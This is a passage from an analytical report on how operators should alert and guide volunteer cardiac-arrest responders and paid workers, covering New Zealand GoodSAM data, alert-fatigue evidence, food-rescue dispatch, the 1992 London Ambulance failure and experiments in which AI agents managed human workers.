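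| Giving a drug | The wrong drug or dose, or a dangerous reaction | Identity document, a current qualification that covers this drug and that the issuer has confirmed, and a selfie at the start of each shift |

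## Choosing whom to alert and how many

An operator with a list of trusted people still has to decide how many to alert for each emergency. Alerting every nearby volunteer at once is best for the patient, because someone is more likely to come quickly. But each alert interrupts someone's day or sleep, and if several people accept, some arrive with nothing to do. Volunteers who often go through this may start ignoring alerts or delete the app, which would make later patients wait longer.

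Henderson, van den Berg and colleagues (2022), in *How should volunteers be dispatched to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest cases?*, express this trade-off as a formal problem. The operator chooses when to alert each volunteer, if at all, so as to

maximise E[*f*(*R*)] subject to E[*N*] ≤ *b*

Here *R* is the time until the first helper arrives, *f*(*R*) is the patient's chance of surviving after that wait, *N* is the number of alerts, and *b* is the operator's budget of alerts per emergency. E means the average over many emergencies. If nearer volunteers are more likely to accept and always arrive sooner, the operator should alert the nearest people first, and then has to decide only how many alerts to send and when.

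Many operators use phased alerting, sending alerts in batches with delays between them so that later batches depend on earlier replies. New Zealand's ambulance service, Hato Hone St John, uses the GoodSAM app to alert the three nearest volunteers, then three more every minute until somebody accepts.

### What happens to an alert

Most alerts get no answer. van den Berg, Henderson and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of phased alerting of community first responders for cardiac arrest*, examined all 29,307 GoodSAM alerts in New Zealand from December 2017 to November 2020:

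| Result | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | 16,174 | 55% |
| Rejected | 7,925 | 27% |
| Accepted, then dropped | 1,199 | 4% |
| Accepted | 4,009 | 14% |

Only 1,776 alerts, or 6%, led to a recorded arrival. The true number is probably higher, because the app records an arrival only if it locates the phone within 50 metres of the scene or the volunteer presses a button, which some forget to do.

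Volunteers accepted 40% of the alerts they saw, so the main problem is getting them to notice alerts. Some unseen alerts went to people who were asleep or away from their phones, and no change to the app would have helped reach them. Even so, an operator may gain more from a louder alarm than from appealing to volunteers' sense of duty.

Counting those who later dropped out, volunteers accepted 17.8% of all alerts. If they reply independently of each other, the chance that at least one of *n* people accepts is 1 − (1 − 0.178)^*n*:

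| Alerts | Chance that somebody accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 30 | 99.7% |

Each alert adds less than the one before. The third raises the chance by 12 percentage points, and the tenth by only three.

Volunteers' replies aren't independent, because most volunteers are asleep at the same time. Suppose volunteers accept 5% of alerts in half of all emergencies and 30.5% in the other half. The average is still about 17.8%, but if seven alerts are sent, at least one volunteer accepts in 30% of the first group and 92% of the second. That is 61% overall, compared with 75% if replies were independent. An operator that sends the same number of alerts at all hours will therefore send too few at night.

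### Simulating different alert policies

van den Berg and colleagues used the New Zealand data to simulate four kinds of policy:

- **All at once.** The app alerts everyone within one kilometre immediately.
- **A fixed number.** It alerts the nearest few, between one and 15, and nobody else.
- **A constant number of open alerts.** It alerts the nearest few and replaces each person who rejects with the next nearest. An unseen alert stays open, so the app doesn't replace it.
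- **Three more each minute.** This is New Zealand's current policy.

Under every policy, the app stops sending alerts once somebody accepts or ten minutes have passed.

The researchers simulated 1,000 cardiac arrests and placed 10, 30 or 100 volunteers at random within a kilometre of each patient. Ten is roughly what Auckland would have if 0.2% of its residents signed up. Thirty is close to the density earlier research recommends, and 100 is their estimate for one of the densest areas in the world. For each arrest, they sampled replies and delays from the real alerts 10,000 times and added a travel time based on distance.

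To turn arrival times into survival, they used a formula from a 2001 study:

survival = 1 / (1 + exp(0.04 + 0.3 × *T*_CPR + 0.14 × (*T*_EMS − *T*_CPR)))

*T*_CPR is the time in minutes from the collapse until the first volunteer or ambulance arrives, and *T*_EMS is the time until the ambulance arrives. The article prints one minus this expression, which is the chance of dying, but the article's results match the version here.

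The researchers set *T*_EMS at 13 minutes. If no volunteer comes, *T*_CPR is also 13, so the sum inside the brackets is 0.04 + 3.9 = 3.94, and survival is 1.9%. Applying that rate to New Zealand's 5,141 cardiac arrests a year gives the 98 survivors the article reports for a system with no volunteers.

Now suppose a volunteer arrives five minutes after the app activates. The researchers add one minute for a witness to react and about two for the call handler to assess the call, so *T*_CPR is about 8.1 minutes. The sum falls to 3.15 and survival rises to 4.1%, which would mean 211 survivors a year if every patient got help that fast. Each minute sooner that a volunteer arrives raises the odds of survival by about 17%.

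### Comparing the policies

A redundant arrival is a volunteer who reaches the scene after the first responder. These are the most useful comparisons from the simulation:

| Volunteers within 1 km | Policy | Survivors a year | Volunteer there within 5 minutes | Alerts per patient | Redundant arrivals per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Three more each minute | 172 | 27% | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| 10 | Six at once | 172 | 37% | 6.0 | 0.37 |
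| 10 | All ten at once | 191 | 42% | 10.0 | 0.92 |
| 30 | Three more each minute | 189 | 35% | 9.0 | 0.58 |
| 30 | Six kept open | 193 | 52% | 7.1 | 0.45 |
| 30 | Seven kept open | 200 | 56% | 8.2 | 0.59 |
| 30 | Fifteen at once | 221 | 73% | 15.0 | 1.71 |
| 30 | All 30 at once | 231 | 81% | 30.0 | 4.32 |

The current policy loses time at the start. More than half the time, none of the first three people alerted ever accepts, and the app waits a minute before alerting the fourth nearest. By then it often has to alert people farther away as well, so it sends more alerts in total and help still arrives later.

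With 30 volunteers nearby, keeping seven alerts open saves 11 more lives a year than the current policy (the article's abstract says ten) and sends fewer alerts. Van den Berg and colleagues say this adds no fatigue, which is nearly right, since it adds only about one redundant arrival for every 90 patients. Keeping six alerts open is better than the current policy on every measure in the table and saves four more lives a year.

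Improving the order of alerts helps much less when only ten volunteers are nearby. Alerting six at once saves as many people as the current policy with slightly less disturbance, but the operator has to disturb more volunteers to save more people.

The yearly figures assume that all 5,141 patients have the same number of volunteers within a kilometre and that every arrest activates the app. Many patients, especially in rural areas, have far fewer people nearby. The table is therefore better for comparing policies than for forecasting how many lives New Zealand would save.

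### Weaknesses of the simulation

The simulation assumes that everyone who accepts an alert also arrives, as its count of redundant arrivals shows. Seven alerts bring an average of 7 × 0.178 = 1.25 acceptances, and there is a 75% chance of at least one. That leaves an average of 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.50 acceptances beyond the first, which matches the number of redundant arrivals the article gives for seven alerts at once.

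In the real data, only about a third of those who accepted had a recorded arrival. At that rate, seven alerts would bring at least one person to 35% of patients, with 0.07 redundant arrivals per patient. The true benefit and crowding probably lie between these figures and the higher ones in the table, so an operator that wants the table's results would have to send more alerts.

The travel times also look too short for distant volunteers. The researchers' formula gives 3.6 minutes for someone 300 metres away and only 4.8 for someone a kilometre away. This is partly because people drive longer distances. But the researchers could measure speed only for volunteers who reached the patient, and a slow volunteer who sets off from a kilometre away is more likely to give up. The simulation therefore probably overestimates how useful distant volunteers are.

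When Munich's operator widened the alert radius from 400 to 600 metres in 2023, the acceptance rate rose from 9% to 22%, but only 45% of responders then arrived before the ambulance, according to *Reasons why smartphone-alerted first responders abort missions*. After the change, the app estimated a trip of under two minutes, but responders took three and a half minutes on average.

Volunteers also aren't spread evenly around patients. *Modeling the Impact of Community First Responders*, by the same research team, includes a case study of Auckland and accounts for the fact that people recruited in one district may be elsewhere in the city at other times of day. A suburb with 30 volunteers at night may have only ten at noon. Measuring distance in a straight line probably matters less, because the speeds come from real trips and already reflect some detours.

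A more serious problem is that the survival formula doesn't account for bystanders, because it counts CPR as starting only when the first volunteer or ambulance arrives. If the patient's wife is already giving chest compressions with a call handler's help, a volunteer adds much less.

The long wait for an ambulance also raises the estimated benefit of volunteers. If the crew came seven minutes after the call, as in Copenhagen, it would arrive about five minutes after the app activated. Under New Zealand's current policy, a volunteer arrives within those five minutes for about a third of patients who have 30 volunteers nearby. The formula would show no benefit for the rest, because the ambulance would reach them first.

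van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that volunteers improve survival. HeartRunner found no improvement, and researchers at the University of Southern Denmark found no difference in survival between patients first treated by a volunteer or other first responder and those treated only once the ambulance came. That second comparison isn't randomised. The simulated gain from the current policy is 91 lives among 5,141 patients, or 1.8 per 100, which is small enough for HeartRunner to have missed.

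The ranking of the policies is more reliable than the estimated number of lives saved, because a policy that gets somebody to the emergency sooner with fewer alerts is better under any formula in which waiting is harmful.

### Are extra responders really redundant?

A second or third volunteer can be useful, because one person can't keep up good chest compressions for long and also fetch a defibrillator and let the ambulance crew in. ScienceNews' *Volunteer responders improve the chances of bystander defibrillation* describes a Danish study in which patients were twice as likely to get a shock from a bystander when one volunteer arrived before the ambulance as when none did. They were 2.9 times as likely with two volunteers and four times as likely with three. Places where three volunteers arrive early probably also have more defibrillators, so the extra people may not have caused all of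 the increase.

Extra volunteers are more useful if the app gives them different jobs. If everyone gets the same instruction, a third volunteer is much more likely to be in the way. Of every five people who accept an alert, Denmark's app sends four to collect a defibrillator on the way and one straight to the patient, according to *Collaboration between emergency physicians and citizen responders in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest resuscitation*. Freiburg's system also assigns separate jobs.

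Arriving too late seems to discourage people more than arriving with others does. In *Integrating smartwatch-based out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection into resuscitation systems*, Dutch volunteers said they estimate whether they can beat the ambulance before they accept an alert. One had become choosier after arriving several times to find the crew already there. An operator should therefore compare each volunteer's expected arrival time with the ambulance's before sending an alert, and skip those who would clearly arrive after it, unless it has another job for them.

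An operator can also prevent crowding by limiting how many people may accept, but this can annoy volunteers who respond too late. Marks, Metelmann and colleagues (2025), in *An app to keep*, surveyed volunteers in a rural German district where only the first two to accept got the job. The number who said they had missed out because others had already taken the mission rose from 13 in the first year to 32 in the third, from about the same number of respondents. Few seem to have minded enough to leave, since 96% still had the app after three years. But only 38% answered that year's survey, and people who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer.

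### How much do alerts tire people?

van den Berg and colleagues count alerts and redundant arrivals, but they don't model what these do to volunteers. They know of no study that measures how much additional alerts reduce later responses, and for that reason they don't recommend any one policy.

In the largest relevant survey, *What motivates and demotivates emergency response volunteers?*, Prytz, Norrblom and colleagues (2023) asked 5,347 Swedish volunteers about their experiences and whether they wanted to continue. "Alarm fatigue", which included finding alerts stressful or too frequent and disliking them at any hour, was the strongest predictor of wanting to stop. Volunteers who scored one standard deviation higher on fatigue scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on motivation (a standardised coefficient of −0.16). Feeling unneeded had half that effect (−0.08), and a sense of helping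 the community had a larger positive effect (0.31).

The survey doesn't show that alerts cause fatigue. Respondents had received only 2.4 alerts on average in the past year, and more than a third had received none and had to imagine how they would feel. Those who had received alerts scored barely higher on fatigue than those who hadn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The analysis also didn't include people who had already quit. The survey is better evidence that some people dislike being on call than that a sixth alert in a year makes them quit.

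Facebook has much more data, although on a less urgent request. Its blood donation tool notifies people about nearby places to donate. In *Matching Algorithms for Blood Donation*, McElfresh, Kroer and colleagues (2021) looked at a month of notifications, hundreds of millions in all. People who had received none in the previous 60 days were about 12% more likely to act on one, for example by calling a blood bank. Only 3% to 4% of notifications led to any action, so the difference is less than half a percentage point. This difference may also be partly due to differences between the people Facebook notified often and those it notified rarely.

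If recent alerts reduced acceptance in New Zealand by a similar proportion, the acceptance rate would fall from 17.8% to about 15.9%. Seven alerts would then bring at least one acceptance 70% of the time instead of 75%. Fatigue on that scale would be a minor problem, because one more alert per emergency would make up for the loss.

The simulation can also help weigh volunteers' fatigue against the lives saved by alerting more of them. With 30 volunteers nearby, alerting all of them instead of keeping seven alerts open saves 31 more lives a year. Each additional life saved requires about 3,600 extra alerts and 620 redundant trips. Both figures roughly double if half of all activations are false alarms. At half an hour a trip and a minute an alert, the doubled figures amount to about 740 hours of volunteers' time per life, which seems justified.

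Volunteers may stop responding if they are alerted too often. If they accepted only a third as often because they were tired of alerts, 30 volunteers would be about as useful as ten are now. Alerting everyone would then save 191 people instead of 231, fewer than the 200 saved by keeping seven alerts open. Acceptance would have to fall by more than half before alerting everyone became the worse policy.

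Operators with about 30 volunteers nearby should probably send more alerts than New Zealand does. Alerting 15 at once gets about two-thirds of the extra benefit of alerting everyone, with fewer than two redundant arrivals per patient. Alerting everyone makes little sense where very many volunteers are nearby. With 100 nearby, saving each extra life would take about 12,800 alerts and 2,200 redundant trips, and 17 or 18 volunteers would arrive for each patient.

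Averages also hide how unevenly alerts are distributed. According to *General practice and cardiac arrest community first response in Ireland*, the median responder in a group of Irish volunteers, mostly family doctors, received 11 alerts between 2016 and 2019, but one received 719. That is about one every two days. A limit per person would protect such a responder without reducing the number of alerts sent for most emergencies.

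### Predicting who will respond

Distance is a poor guide to whom to alert if the nearest volunteer never answers. *Predictive Dispatch of Volunteer First Responders* (Khalemsky, Khalemsky and colleagues, 2023) studied 112 volunteers in Philadelphia who carried naloxone for opioid overdoses. The volunteers ignored 60% of 993 alerts, and the app waited two minutes before alerting someone else.

The researchers trained models to predict who would ignore an alert. A volunteer's past responses were the best predictor, and the best model was right about 75% of the time. That is useful but not impressive, since always predicting "ignored" would have been right about 60% of the time on the full data. When the model predicts that someone will ignore an alert, the researchers propose alerting that person anyway and immediately adding a substitute. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable prediction,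 because if the model is wrong, one extra person is alerted but no responder is lost.

In this group, people who answered an alert (even to say they couldn't come) had received an average of 25 earlier alerts, compared with 21 for people who ignored one. The keenest volunteers may have received more alerts because they stayed in the network longest, so this difference does not rule out alert fatigue.

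### Lessons from food rescue

Organisations that collect surplus food have the same problem with less at stake, so they can experiment more freely. At Food Rescue U.S., volunteers sign up in advance for about 78% of deliveries, and the organisation sends notifications for the rest on the last day. Many of its local managers notify each person at most once a week.

Manshadi and Rodilitz (2020), in *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing*, assume that a volunteer who receives a notification ignores all others for a while. It can therefore be better not to notify someone today. Suppose a volunteer has a 5% chance of taking Monday's delivery and an 80% chance of taking one on Wednesday, but would ignore Wednesday's notification if she received one on Monday. Notifying her on Monday gains 0.05 deliveries on average, but loses 0.8 if she is needed on Wednesday. The organisation should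 wait if the chance that she is needed on Wednesday is above 0.05 / 0.8, or about 6%.

In simulations based on data from three locations, a policy built on this idea completed significantly more deliveries than picking at random among people who had rested for a week. But the researchers assumed the week of inactivity and did not measure it.

412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh used to notify all volunteers within five miles, then all available volunteers if nobody had claimed the delivery after 15 minutes (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2020, *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations*). It later tried a system that picks the volunteers most likely to claim each delivery. In a randomised trial with real volunteers, this system significantly increased the share of deliveries claimed, according to *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*.

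Choosing the volunteers most likely to respond can leave some areas poorly served, though. Tang, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement*, report that under an earlier algorithm of this kind, volunteers completed almost 90% of deliveries downtown but only 40% in some outer suburbs. They propose giving each area its own budget of notifications while keeping the overall average the same.

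Suppose 80% of tasks are downtown, where each person alerted has a 20% chance of accepting, and the rest are in suburbs, where the chance is 5%. If the operator sends ten alerts for every task, somebody accepts 89% of downtown tasks and 40% of suburban ones. If it instead sends seven alerts for each downtown task and 22 for each suburban one, the average is still ten, but the rates become 79% and 68%. This makes the service much fairer and lowers overall acceptance only slightly, from 79% to 77%.

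Tang and colleagues treat the choice of volunteers as a "restless bandit" problem. Each volunteer's state, such as active or inactive, can change with or without an alert, and the operator can alert only a limited number of people at a time. A standard method gives each volunteer a score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest hypothetical fee per alert that would make alerting them now no better than leaving them alone. The operator alerts the volunteers with the highest scores. This method takes future availability into account without calculating every possible combination of volunteers.

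### What a dispatching agent should optimise

An agent that tries only to fill the current task quickly will keep asking the same reliable people and will neglect places where few people accept. It should instead try to get the most useful help over several months. For each person it could ask, it should compare two quantities:

1. The gain now is the value of the task multiplied by how much this alert raises the chance that somebody arrives in time.
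2. The loss later is the value of the help this person will no longer give to others because of the alert.

The agent should send the alert only if the gain is larger. For a cardiac arrest, the value is so high that even a tenth or fifteenth alert may be worthwhile. For a parcel, it may be best to ask one person and wait. If 17.8% of people accept and each gets two minutes to answer, an agent that asks one person at a time takes about nine minutes on average to reach someone who will accept. That delay is far too long for a cardiac arrest but doesn't matter for a parcel.

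Some limits should apply whatever the calculation shows. The operator should cap the number of routine requests each person gets in a week, set a minimum standard of service for every neighbourhood, and let people choose quiet hours. Only life-threatening emergencies should override the weekly cap, and only for people who have agreed to this.

The operator also has to choose the right measure of success. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports that SAHELI, a maternal and child health project that can make only a fixed number of service calls each week, aims for lasting engagement rather than a brief rise when it chooses whom to call. For a dispatching agent, the equivalent is to count tasks that did some good and people still willing to help six months later, since a high acceptance rate this week may only mean that the agent is wearing out its best people.

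Because nobody knows how much fatigue alerts cause, the operator should measure it. It could randomly assign some volunteers a lower weekly cap on routine requests, then compare how often they and the other volunteers accept requests over the next six months, counting anyone who deletes the app as accepting none. Written feedback can give earlier warning. 412 Food Rescue asks for comments after each trip, but *RescueLens* (2025) reports that, according to one organiser, staff can't keep track of the comments as much as they need to. A language model can read every comment and pass complaints to a person.

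Paid workers get tired of unpaid effort. On RentAHuman in February, people sent about four applications for every available place, so most applications led to no pay. An agent that needs one worker should stop taking applications once it has enough good candidates, and promptly tell the applicants it didn't choose. If it sends two people to an urgent task in case one fails to arrive, it should pay both, since the second made the trip at its request.

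## Guiding the responder after acceptance

Many people who accept an alert never get to help a patient. Pagnoni and colleagues cite a survey of PulsePoint users in which 23% of those notified responded. Of those who responded, 28% didn't reach the scene, and only 32% of those who got there found someone unconscious and not breathing normally. At these rates, out of 1,000 people notified, about 230 would respond, 166 would arrive and 53 would find a likely cardiac arrest.

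False alarms explain much of the last drop. Interviews are more informative about the problems on the way. In *Smartphone activated community first responders' experiences of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests alerts*, Södersved Källestedt, Lindén and Bjurling-Sjöberg (2022) interviewed 14 Swedish volunteers about 31 alerts, 25 of which the volunteers had accepted. They gave CPR or used a defibrillator in six of the accepted alerts and helped in other ways, such as supporting relatives, in another six. In 11 they arrived but had nothing to do, and in two they never reached the patient. People who agree to an interview are probably keener than most, so other volunteers may do worse.

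### Finding the patient

A correct street address may not be enough. In New Zealand, the GoodSAM app doesn't receive flat or unit numbers, so a responder can arrive at a block of flats without knowing which door to knock on, according to St John's responder bulletin *First on scene* (2025). One of the Swedish volunteers arrived first and had to search for the right house. The volunteers asked for more precise locations and for door codes.

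St John adds nothing to its alerts because they go out automatically early in the call, when the information is often incomplete or wrong, and because privacy law limits what the service may share about a patient. These are good reasons to leave out a diagnosis but weaker reasons to leave out a flat number, since the responder can't do the job without it. St John is working on sending flat numbers.

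An operator could send the alert at once, but send the flat number and door code only to someone who accepts. Most of the people alerted never accept, so they would not see the code.

The app can also be wrong about where the responder is. GoodSAM updates positions periodically from GPS, Wi-Fi and mobile phone masts, and may alert people to an emergency near a place they have already left. Responders can make the updates more accurate, but this drains the battery faster. Some have received alerts for places more than 20 km away where their phone had never been, a fault that St John had not fixed by October 2025. The service now alerts the six closest responders, up from three, and gives each a minute to answer, so an alert based on an outdated position wastes one of the six places.

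### Fetching a defibrillator

The app told the Swedish volunteers to bring a defibrillator in eight of the 25 alerts they accepted. They brought one in two of those cases. In another, the volunteer tried but couldn't get to any device. In the other five, the volunteer went straight to the patient because the defibrillator was too far away or locked up. Many volunteers in the SAMBA trial also ignored this instruction, and the interviews suggest that some had good reason to. One volunteer now drives around in advance to check where the defibrillators are and how to reach them.

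Locked buildings are a common obstacle to fetching a defibrillator. In October 2020, only 48.1% of the roughly 6,500 registered defibrillators in Denmark's Capital Region were accessible 24 hours a day, according to *Collaboration between emergency physicians and citizen responders in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest resuscitation*. The Danish app uses the registry's opening hours, so it can avoid sending people to a closed office, but only if the owners keep those hours up to date.

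Operators should also measure distances along real routes rather than in straight lines. In a study of GoodSAM that Pagnoni and colleagues cite, real routes were typically 200 to 300 metres longer, and using them changed which defibrillator was nearest in 26% of cases. A person jogging at 2.5 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover an extra 250 metres. Operators should let the responder skip the detour for a defibrillator if the door to it is locked. A dispatching agent that tells a worker to pick up a key or a ladder first needs to take the same precautions.

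### Wrong statuses and cancelled jobs

The operator has to know which responders are still on their way and which have arrived, but GoodSAM fails to record some arrivals. One Swedish volunteer wanted to confirm their arrival in the app and be connected automatically to the dispatch centre. This would fill in missing arrivals and let volunteers ask the centre for help.

Some settings mislead responders. In New Zealand, GoodSAM still sends alerts to people who have switched to "Off Duty". A person who has been drinking may choose that setting and think it will stop the alerts. St John asks people in this position to tap "Decline", which passes the alert to the next person. If they ignore the alert, help may reach the patient a minute later.

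St John may cancel an alert because the patient doesn't need CPR, the ambulance arrived sooner than expected, or the call handler has learned that the scene may be unsafe. In Western Australia, St John WA's *First Responder FAQs* tell responders not to attend an incident that the app shows as "cancelled" or "completed". But somebody running with a phone in their pocket may not look at the screen again, and the feature needs an internet connection. It is hard to know how often people miss a cancellation. Missing one is most dangerous when the scene is unsafe, because the responder may walk into a threat that the call handler already knows about.

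A cancellation should be as loud as the original alert and ask the responder to reply. If they don't, someone should phone them. The message should also briefly give the reason, because a responder already at the door needs to leave at once if there is a weapon inside, but can offer to help if the ambulance has just arrived.

### Arrival and handover

The people at the scene may not expect a volunteer. St John WA advises responders to give their name, explain that they are a community first responder and ask whether they can help until the ambulance comes. Without an introduction, people may mistake a volunteer for someone else. A patient's husband took one Swedish volunteer for an ambulance worker, and ambulance crews sometimes took volunteers for relatives. Volunteers also had trouble getting other volunteers to stand back.

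Of 53 emergency doctors in Copenhagen who had worked with volunteers, 37 also found it hard to tell them from relatives, and 11 said that volunteers had distracted them by getting in the way or taking up time with talk. Many of the doctors had met volunteers more than ten times, so these problems probably affect a much smaller share of emergencies than of doctors. Most of the doctors found the collaboration helpful. Forty kept using volunteers who had arrived before them, usually to continue chest compressions, but only 14 gave jobs to volunteers who arrived after them.

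At handover, responders in New Zealand should expect the crew to ask what they have learned about the patient and what they have done. St John WA asks responders to give a brief handover and to leave if the crew no longer needs them. An app could make the handover easier by showing a few prompts, such as when the patient collapsed, when CPR began and how many shocks the defibrillator gave.

Paid tasks need a handover too. A photo can prove a worker visited an elderly man, but it doesn't show who is looking after him now. The agent should keep the job open until a named person has taken over or the man has confirmed he needs nothing more.

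Both services let responders pull out. St John tells them that if they have any concern about safety, they should not enter, but step back and call the emergency number. St John WA lets its responders stop at any time, even after they arrive, and reminds them that an ambulance is coming regardless. This makes it much easier to refuse, because responders can protect themselves without leaving the patient with no help.

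### The London ambulance failure of 1992

Errors in responders' recorded positions and statuses are far more dangerous when the ordinary service depends on that data. On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began using software to choose ambulances for emergency calls across the city, a job staff had previously done with paper forms. The official *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (Page, Williams and Boyd, 1993) concluded that the software needed near-perfect information about where every ambulance was and what its crew was doing.

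It did not get this information, and each error made others more likely:

1. Radio black spots and congestion blocked some reports from ambulances. Crews under pressure also pressed the wrong status buttons, or none.
2. The software then sent several ambulances to one call, or overlooked the nearest one. This left fewer ambulances for everyone else.
3. Calls waited longer, and warnings piled up on the control room's screens faster than staff could deal with them. Older warnings scrolled out of sight.
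4. People who had been waiting rang again, which lengthened the queue for new callers. Frustrated crews used the radio more, which added to the congestion and made the software's information even worse.

The inquiry found that the computer had largely worked as its designers intended, but that the design could not handle imperfect information. The service had also gone live without a paper backup, so when staff stopped trusting the screen, they had no current record of their own.

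On the second day, managers returned to a partly manual arrangement. Call takers still typed the details into the computer, but it printed them out and staff chose the ambulances. This worked for about a week. Then, early on 4 November, the system slowed down and locked up. Each time the system sent a vehicle, code that a programmer had left in took up a little of the server's memory and never released it.

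The service had a backup server for such a failure, but the suppliers had set up the switchover only for the fully paperless system, not the version with printers that staff were now using. The control room went back to paper, telephones and voice radio.

### An AI agent in charge of two workers in Cairo

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) is the best account of an AI agent directing people over several days. In an October 2026 experiment, OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol managed two paid workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to produce as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it produced two.

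The workers made about 0.45 and 0.76 mistakes an hour, such as misreading an instruction or changing their route without mentioning it. That comes to roughly 23 mistakes in 38 hours of work. If mistakes occur randomly at the average of these rates, a two-hour errand has a 70% chance of at least one. An agent should therefore expect mistakes on most long errands, even with willing workers.

The spending records also became unreliable, much as the ambulance records had in London. Each spending request set aside part of the budget until a worker reported paying or cancelling, which workers often forgot to do. On the last afternoon, 17 of 33 requests were still open and the agent saw only about 100 pounds available, although the workers reported paying just 3,045 pounds over the whole project. Between 13:00 and 16:00, 21 of the agent's 78 messages were about bookkeeping.

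But Ahmed and Khalil put more of the blame on the agent's own decisions. A shop had five suitable lamp stands at 180 pounds each, and the agent bought only one. It later spent 865 pounds on rides across the city to have parts wired, more than the other four stands would have cost.

The agent stopped responding at 16:07 on the last day because the company providing the model had run out of computing capacity. The lamps had to reach an address by 17:00, and the agent had not told the workers when to leave. At 16:25 one of them proposed setting off anyway. The workers' initiative was the fallback, and it might not have been enough if they had known less about the plan.

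Ahmed and Khalil had prepared for other problems. They told the two workers to refuse anything unethical, illegal or risky to their health, and paid them for their time from a separate budget, so refusing need not have cost them money. Either worker could also stop the whole project with a command the agent could not see. Workers have much less protection on RentAHuman, where the requester who gave a bad instruction may also decide whether to release payment.

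The researchers then rebuilt the first two shifts as a simulation, with another AI model playing the workers and shops. GPT-6.1 Sol produced 1.0 lamp on average. With a page of notes on where to buy parts, who could wire them and what had gone wrong before, it produced 9.2. The notes raised the average for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 2.2 to 4.6. In one Opus run, a simulated worker offered to search a district where two shops sold the missing stands. The agent declined and finished with no lamps.

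These results suggest that local knowledge matters a lot and that agents don't always use it when a worker offers it. The size of the improvement is less reliable, because the researchers based the notes on GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes and have no evidence that simulation scores predict how an agent performs with real workers.

### AI-run shops and cafés

Longer experiments exist but are less well documented. RentAHuman's Y Combinator profile gives no results from its AI-managed laundromat. More is known about a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm that AI agents run for the company Andon Labs.

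The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged more training, but it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. In *the first human fired by ai* (Pirate Wires, 2026), another employee said the job was the easiest he had ever had and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity".

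In the café, the agent Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and repeatedly missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson blames the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the model can no longer use it. An agent with this weakness could also lose track of a person it had sent somewhere.

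The staff caught some errors before they did any harm. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. They could see the oven and felt free to object. A stranger hired for one job may not know the place well enough to notice such a mistake.

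PC Gamer reports that the café agent also often messaged baristas outside working hours. That is only annoying in a café, but a worker who gets many unimportant messages may miss the one that cancels a job.

Workers at the shop have regular contracts with Andon Labs and guaranteed pay, so their livelihood doesn't depend on the agent's judgement alone. The experiments show that an agent can run a small workplace badly without much harm to its staff, as long as people oversee it. They are poor evidence about agents that hire strangers without oversight.

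### Working rules for a dispatching agent

There is no standard way yet for an agent to hand a job to a person. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes the practice as a way of escalating problems to people and not as a settled protocol. Until one exists, the operator has to decide what the agent and the worker must tell each other, and what happens if one of them goes silent. These defaults would prevent many of the failures above:

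| Stage | What the agent sends or asks | If the worker doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The exact place, the task, the deadline and a human's phone number | Offer the job to someone else |
| Journey | Changes only, with a request to confirm each one | Phone the worker |
| Arrival | Whether the place matches the description and looks safe | Alert the human contact |
| Cancellation | An order to stop, the reason, and pay for the time already spent | Phone the worker, and keep the job open until they confirm |
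| End of the job | What the worker did and who has taken over | Alert the human contact |

The agent should confirm the location in two independent ways. A map pin calculated from a mistyped address will point to the same wrong house, but a photo of the entrance or a call to the resident can reveal the mistake. If 2% of addresses are wrong and the second check catches nine in ten of those errors, trips to the wrong place fall from one in 50 to one in 500.

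Workers should be able to question or refuse an instruction without losing pay for time already spent. If a worker reports that the plan doesn't fit what they can see, the agent should stop and reconsider. Safety concerns should go to a person, and workers must be able to reach that person without going through the agent, as with the hidden stop command in Cairo. The person must get few enough messages to read each one properly, so routine questions about receipts should go elsewhere.

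The agent should keep its list of open jobs in a database outside the model's memory and regularly check the list against workers' reports. Neither measure is enough alone. Mona lost track of its orders because they had dropped out of its context window, while the agent in Cairo had a complete ledger that was wrong.

Every job also needs instructions for what to do if the agent stops responding. Rides in Cairo typically took 1.5 to 2 times as long as the app had quoted. If a delivery is due at 17:00 and the app quotes a 40-minute ride, the first message could tell the worker to leave by 15:40 unless they hear otherwise, which allows for the ride taking twice as long as quoted.

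The ordinary service must still respond to anything urgent, whatever the agent does. An agent that sends a neighbour to a man who may have collapsed should call an ambulance first, and it should never cancel the ambulance because the neighbour has accepted. The operator also needs a person who can take over all open jobs from a current copy of the list. The operator should rehearse this handover by switching the agent off during a normal working day, because London's backup server was no use in the setup staff were actually using.

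## Protecting the people who are sent

Volunteers rarely get hurt on the way to a cardiac arrest, and few report severe distress afterwards. But nearly all the evidence comes from emergency services that avoid sending volunteers to dangerous scenes and check on them. The low rates therefore don't show that an AI agent can safely send paid strangers on errands.

### Injuries on the way to the patient

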